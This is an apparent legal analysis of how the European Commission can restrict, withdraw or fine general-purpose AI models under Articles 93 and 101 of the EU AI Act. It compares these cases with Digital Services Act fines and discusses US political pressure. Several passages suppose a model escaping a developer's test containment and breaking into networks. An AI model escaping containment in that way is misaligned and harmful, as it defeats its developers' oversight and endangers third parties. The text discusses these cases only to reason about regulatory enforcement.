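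Even a precise commitment needs checking. In 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of web browsers. It then left the choice out of a later version of Windows for 14 months, so about 15 million users never saw it, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million. A broken commitment about a laboratory's internal tests would be far harder to notice than a choice missing from millions of screens.

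The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to reopen closed fine proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested", and the provider could argue that it had offered the measure itself.

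A provider gains little by prolonging a structured dialogue, because the Commission's invitation to it restarts the period for imposing a fine. That period is normally five years from the breach, and restarting it can extend it up to a general limit of ten years.

Both sides have reasons to settle the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The Commission could lose in court over whether the Act covers testing before release, and by settling, the companies would avoid a finding that they broke the law. But a settlement would leave the legal question open for the next company. The Commission should at least publish any commitments the companies make, without sensitive security details, so that other developers can see what it expects.

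### A model served from outside the EU

Most leading models run in data centres that the provider controls, often in the United States, and customers use them over the internet. Article 93 works best for these models because the provider can tighten the safeguards for all its customers at once, or close accounts with European billing addresses. Some people would get round a block by hiding their location, but few large companies would.

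A more serious problem is that point (c) concerns supply to the Union market, while an attack can come from anywhere. If the Commission had a model withdrawn because it could break into hospital networks, a criminal in Brazil could still use it against a hospital in Lyon, but the hospital's security staff could no longer use it to find weaknesses in its network first.

Mitigation would often protect Europeans better than restricting the model, because point (b) does not limit the changes to European customers. A provider that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests will probably do so everywhere, since maintaining two versions costs money. If it made the change only in Europe, the Commission could argue that the provider had not mitigated the risk to the Union.

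A withdrawal would also disrupt European companies that had built their products on the model, and the Commission would have to take this into account, perhaps by giving them time to switch. It would also have to expect a reaction from the US government. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July. Taking a leading American model away from European customers could easily provoke a stronger reaction than the fine did.

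### A model with openly released weights

A provider that releases a model under an open licence still has the duties for systemic risk, as Arab48 explains. But once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can do very little about a danger. It can delete its official copy and ask hosting platforms to remove theirs, although Article 93 gives the Commission no power over a platform that is not itself the provider. It cannot delete the copies on thousands of private computers, and it usually does not know who has them, so a full recall is practically impossible.

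Mitigation has the same weakness. The provider can publish a safer version, but anyone who already has a copy of the dangerous one can keep it. People with some technical skill can also remove many safeguards by training the model further.

If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn from the market, European banks and software companies would probably stop building on it. But criminals would mostly ignore the order, so it would restrict honest users more than dishonest ones. A provider could reasonably argue that the measure was not "appropriate".

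The Commission therefore has to act before the release to prevent the harm. Providers must notify it of the most advanced models, which gives it some warning. It could ask the provider to offer the model only through its own servers for the first few months, so that testers can look for dangerous capabilities while the provider can still switch the model off. The provider could make this a binding commitment, but Article 93 does not make staged releases a general rule.

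### A model used only inside its developer

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has said that the Act's rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48. But point (c) concerns supply to the market. A company that uses a model only for its own research has not supplied it to anyone, so the Commission has nothing to restrict, withdraw or recall. The research exemption may also put the model outside the Act altogether.

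The Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. Even then, a withdrawal might achieve little, because the company could stop using the model for its European products and keep running it in California. The model could still escape from a test there and break into European networks.

A demand for mitigation would suit this danger better, because the Commission could require stronger barriers or limit what the company's agents may do on their own. But the Commission would first have to evaluate the model, and the company could refuse access by arguing that the Act does not apply.

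Commitments are more promising here. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU, so they could agree to use the same containment for unreleased models as part of a settlement about released ones. A laboratory with no European customers would have little reason to agree, and the Commission would have almost nothing to threaten it with.

### Urgent action

The Act does not require the Commission to go through all the earlier steps before it requests a restriction. Questions, an evaluation and a demand for mitigation could take months, which would be too slow if an attack on hospitals could spread within hours. The Commission can request a restriction under point (c) without an evaluation, and the structured dialogue is optional. The Implementing Regulation also confirms that the Commission may use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings for a fine.

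Providers normally have a right to comment before an authority acts. Article 94 gives them the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which allows a company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the authority may act immediately and hear the company afterwards.

The Implementing Regulation also allows interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious damage while the Commission looks into a case. They differ from a restriction under Article 93 in several ways:

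| | Restriction under point (c) | Interim measure |
|---|---|---|
| Is an evaluation required? | No | No |
| Must there be signs of an infringement? | The text does not require it | Yes, a "prima facie" finding, meaning that an infringement appears likely at first sight |
| Must the case be urgent? | No | Yes, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest |
| When can the Commission use it? | At any time | Before it opens proceedings for a fine |
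| Where is the power? | In the AI Act | In the Implementing Regulation |

If the provider had followed all the rules and users then discovered a dangerous ability that nobody had foreseen, an interim measure would not help because there would be no infringement. The Commission would have to use point (c).

It is also strange that the Commission can order interim measures here only "before opening proceedings", since under competition law it can order them while proceedings are under way. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it may therefore lose this option for the conduct those proceedings cover.

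The Commission can use an interim measure to block a model's release. The Next Web says the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they come out in Europe, but providers do not need its approval to release them, so an interim measure is the closest the rules come to a veto. The Commission would still need signs of an infringement, which are hard to find before release because most duties begin only then. The clearest case would be a company that had failed to notify the Commission of the model, because that duty can begin earlier.

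A provider could also challenge the rule itself, because the AI Act does not mention interim measures against providers of models. The Commission based the Implementing Regulation partly on Article 101, which requires it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it, and a power to keep a product off the market looks like more than a detail. The Commission could answer that point (c) already allows it to restrict models and that the new rule only sets out how to do so quickly.

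In April 2026, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, said the draft would benefit from "significant improvements". If the Commission used an interim measure against a large provider, the provider would probably challenge it in court.

In an emergency, the Commission would probably be safer relying on point (c), which the Parliament and the Council adopted themselves. It could ask the provider to switch off only the dangerous function for a few weeks while the AI Office tests the model. This would be much easier to defend as "necessary and appropriate" than withdrawing the whole model, and the provider could quickly restore the function if the tests found no serious danger.

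## Fines, the provider's defence and review by the Court

If a provider refuses to restrict a dangerous model, the Commission's main sanction is a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. The Commission cannot switch the model off itself. By early December 2026, it had not announced any such fine.

### The four grounds for a fine

Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

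| Ground | Formal step needed first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Infringes the relevant provisions of the Act | None | A company never assesses whether its advanced model can help with cyberattacks. |
| (b) Fails to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | A request for information | A company leaves a failed safety test out of its reply. |
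| (c) Fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 | A demand for a measure | A company keeps selling a model that the Commission has told it to withdraw. |
| (d) Fails to give access to a model for an evaluation | A request for access | A company offers only the public version when the Commission has asked for one without safeguards. |

A fine can therefore come at any step. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told companies when the powers took effect that refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", according to The Next Web. The Commission could fine a company with a safe model for one misleading letter. It could also fine a company without testing its model, if the company's own documents proved that it had broken its duties.

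The scope of ground (b) is less clear. The part about incorrect information does not mention a request, so the Commission might try to use it to fine a company for a misleading model report submitted under the Code of Practice. The company would answer that the ground covers only replies to formal requests. That is probably right, because a request under Article 91 has to warn the company about fines for misleading answers, and the Code's reports come with no such warning. The Commission could avoid the argument by asking for the same facts in a formal request.

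### Intent and negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds intent or negligence, so a harmful accident is not enough. Article 101 does not define these terms, but the Court of Justice interpreted them for data protection law in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company's tenant records. Under that ruling, an authority may fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. The company's management need not have known about the conduct.

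Suppose a model breaks out of a test because an engineer left it connected to the internet. If the company had no procedure for checking connections, or had ignored an earlier escape, the Commission could probably show negligence even if the chief executive had never heard of the test. Negligence would be much harder to show if the company had used the best available methods and the model had exploited a flaw nobody knew about.

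A provider might also say that it honestly misread the law, for example by believing the Act exempts all testing before release. This defence rarely works in EU competition law. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court held that following a lawyer's advice does not exempt a company from a fine. But an AI company could point to the Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase. A remark to the press is not a formal assurance, but it would make negligence somewhat harder to prove.

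### The ceiling

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

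The ceiling for the smallest company in the table is three-quarters of a year's turnover. Under Article 99, which sets the penalties for most other breaches of the Act, small and medium-sized companies and start-ups face the lower of the two amounts, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. Article 101 has no equivalent rule. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate, so it could hardly fine a start-up €15 million for a late document.

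Christoph calculates that the percentage would allow a fine of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He adds that the General Data Protection Regulation (4%) and the Digital Services Act (6%) set higher percentages.

The choice of year can make a large difference because leading AI companies grow so quickly. In competition law, the "preceding" year is normally the last full year before the Commission's decision, not the last full year before the infringement. If the same applies here, the maximum fine for a company whose turnover grew from €10 billion to €30 billion during an investigation would rise from €300 million to €900 million.

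### Where the figures of 1% and 7% come from

Article 101 sets one ceiling for all four grounds, but some accounts give figures that do not appear in it. Christoph puts the maximum for withholding information or refusing access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The summary in INNOQ's *Penalties for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives 7% or €30 million for withholding information.

Both percentages appear in Article 99, which may explain the mistake. Sorena lists the maximum fines under that article as 7% for practices the Act bans and 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

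Competition law also caps fines for misleading answers at 1% of turnover, compared with 10% for a cartel. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under the lower cap for misleading it about the takeover of WhatsApp. A lower cap may let a company gain by hiding evidence, if the fine for a false answer is smaller than the fine the evidence would lead to. The AI Act's single cap removes at least part of that incentive.

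### How the Commission sets the amount

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and keep the amount proportionate. The fine must also be dissuasive, which means large enough that a big company would not treat it as an ordinary business expense.

When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should lower or raise the fine. A provider that kept its promises could reasonably expect a lower fine, while one that promised to check its test environments but never did could reasonably expect a higher one.

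Duration is especially important because the Commission apparently cannot fine a model provider for each day a breach continues. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, but does not empower the Commission to impose one. The AI Office can impose such payments in cases about AI systems. If a company refused access to a model and kept refusing after it had paid a fine, the Commission would presumably have to make a new request and begin another case.

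### What opening proceedings means

In July 2026, the Commission adopted the procedural rules that Article 101(6) requires, in the same Implementing Regulation that covers evaluations. Under these rules, opening proceedings starts a formal case that may end in a fine. The rules set no minimum level of evidence for opening proceedings and no deadline for finishing the case. They also do not require a public announcement, although the Commission usually makes one when it opens a case under its other digital laws.

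If the Commission opens the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg says it is planning, neither company will have to change anything immediately. The Commission, however, will have to end each case with a formal decision, even if it finds no grounds for a fine. A downstream provider whose complaint led to a case may comment before the Commission closes it, but these rules give no such right to a whistleblower or researcher who supplied the evidence.

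### The right to reply

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings that set out the case against the company, and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.

This could be tight for a dispute about how a model behaved in thousands of tests. Competition law also lets a company argue its case at an oral hearing led by an official independent of the investigators. The rules for AI models provide only for written observations.

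The provider can see the Commission's evidence only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but may not show it to the provider. For example, if the Commission compared OpenAI's containment with a competitor's confidential figures, OpenAI's outside experts could check whether the comparison was fair. Its own engineers might notice a mistake sooner, but they could not read the figures.

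The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel, so a provider would probably not learn whether some Panel members had doubted the evidence behind an alert. Experts can discuss a case more frankly if they know the provider will not read their emails, but the provider may lose some of its best arguments.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance rules. That article, which the British government's legislation website reproduces as *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to give the company time to respond, state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it without delay and tell the company how to challenge it. These rights are most useful against a demand to change or withdraw a model, because the 21-day rule applies only to fines.

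Providers can probably also rely on the Court's case law on investigations. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones, but may not force a company to admit an infringement. On this basis, the Commission could ask which machines in a test had an internet connection, but could not make the provider explain why it had negligently failed to contain its model.

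### Review by the Court

A provider has two months to challenge a fine before the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the higher court, the Court of Justice.

Article 101 gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means it may cancel, reduce or increase them. If the judges thought a fine of €500 million should have been €200 million, they could set the lower amount themselves. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the Court slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF.

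The Court has less freedom when a provider challenges a demand to withdraw its model. It can annul the demand but cannot replace it with a milder one. The demand remains in force during the case unless the provider persuades the Court to suspend it. If the model has only a few months of commercial life left, the decision on suspension could matter more to the provider than the final judgment.

The EU courts usually leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they still check whether the evidence is accurate and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but the General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was incomplete. The Commission could lose an AI case for a similar reason if it relied on badly designed model tests.

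### How long a fine might take

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long a case might take. By July 2026 it had issued three fines under that law, against the social network X and the Chinese online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) gives the dates for the X case. The Temu investigation began in October 2024, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană va amenda Temu cu 200 de milioane de euro*. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports the latest penalty.

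| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine imposed | Time taken | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months | €120 million |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | Almost 19 months | €200 million |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million |

If the Commission opened a case against an AI company in January 2027 and took as long as it did in these three cases, it would impose a fine between August 2028 and May 2029.

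An AI case could take even longer. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act could draw on years of competition cases and had more staff than the AI Office. But a simple case could be much quicker. If a company refused to answer a request for information, the Commission would mainly have to prove that it sent the request and received no proper reply.

The Temu case is the most similar to one about systemic risk in AI, because the Commission fined the company for a poor risk assessment. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the assessment underestimated concrete risks and lacked solid evidence (quoted in Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). Besides reviewing the company's paperwork, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu, and a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic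 safety tests. In an AI case, a model evaluation could similarly show that a danger the provider had called unlikely was easy to find.

Temu replied that the decision concerned its 2024 assessment and did not reflect its current systems. AI companies will be able to make this argument more often, because their models change faster. It is fair when considering what a company still needs to fix, but it does not excuse an assessment that was inadequate when it was made.

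The Digital Services Act also makes it easier to combine a fine with required changes. Temu had to send the Commission an action plan by the end of August 2026. In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its violations, subject to an independent audit, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. Article 101 doesn't require a company to submit such a plan, so the Commission would also need to demand changes under Article 93 or negotiate commitments. Otherwise, an AI company could pay its fine and continue as before, at the risk of a second case.

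### The X appeal and the question of whose turnover counts

X challenged its fine in February 2026, alleging a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and violations of its right to defend itself (The Brussels Times, *X appeals €120m EU fine over digital services breaches*). On 24 September, the US government asked the General Court for permission to support X. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes the case as the first challenge to enforcement of the Digital Services Act to reach that court, so the judgment could influence how the Commission handles AI cases.

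The US government objects that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. A leading AI provider would struggle to make this argument, because the AI Act applies only when a company places its model on the EU market.

The American objection to how the Commission calculated turnover may be more important. The Commission based the fine on the turnover of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk" or, alternatively, that of X's holding company. The Justice Department says this included American companies that have nothing to do with X's services.

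The same dispute could arise under Article 101, which refers to the turnover of "providers". For a provider with an annual turnover of €300 million in a group with €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €15 million if only the provider's turnover counted, but €3 billion if the group's did. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court calculated the maximum from the turnover of the whole economic unit, but it relied on a recital of the data protection regulation that refers to competition law, and Article 101 contains no such reference. The Court still has good reason to reject a reading that counts only the provider's turnover, because it would let a large group limit its exposure by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

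### Political independence

The College of Commissioners, whose members are also responsible for trade, defence and relations with Washington, would have to approve a fine on an American AI company. Critics would prefer a separate agency, closer to the independent AI Office that the European Parliament proposed in 2023. Such an agency could decide on the evidence alone, without considering the risk of tariffs on European cars.

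Washington has put pressure on the Commission over its fines on American companies. President Trump called the fine on X "censorship", Gulf News reports, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. Trade concerns have also come from within the College of Commissioners. In September 2025, the Trade Commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a competition fine on Google for several days during a dispute over American tariffs.

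The Commission eventually fined both Google and X. In its statement *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the X decision as enforcement despite political pressure. After the American application to the General Court, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to legislate and was enforcing its laws objectively. He did not expect the case to affect trade talks, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

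These fines show that the Commission can withstand pressure, but they are weak evidence that it always does, because outsiders cannot see the cases it delayed, narrowed or never opened. Court review does little to address this, since a company can challenge a fine it considers too high, but hardly anyone can challenge a decision not to investigate.

Defenders of the Commission's role point out that independent national authorities have enforced data protection law slowly and unevenly. This is a good argument against giving 27 national authorities power over AI models, but a much weaker one against a single European agency, which could be both central and independent.

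There are better reasons to keep the final decision with the Commission. Since *Meroni* (1958), the Court has limited how much discretion EU institutions may hand over to other bodies, so an agency might not be allowed to make the broadest judgements about when a restriction is "necessary and appropriate". A new agency would also take years to set up and would have to compete with the AI Office for the same few specialists. And taking a widely used model off the market would affect so many businesses that someone answerable to the European Parliament should probably make that decision.

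Reforms could separate the technical findings from the political decision while leaving the power to fine with the Commission. For example, the AI Office could publish its conclusions about a model's danger, without sensitive details, before the College of Commissioners votes. The Commissioners could still decide that a fine or restriction was unwise, but they would find it harder to present a diplomatic decision as a technical one.
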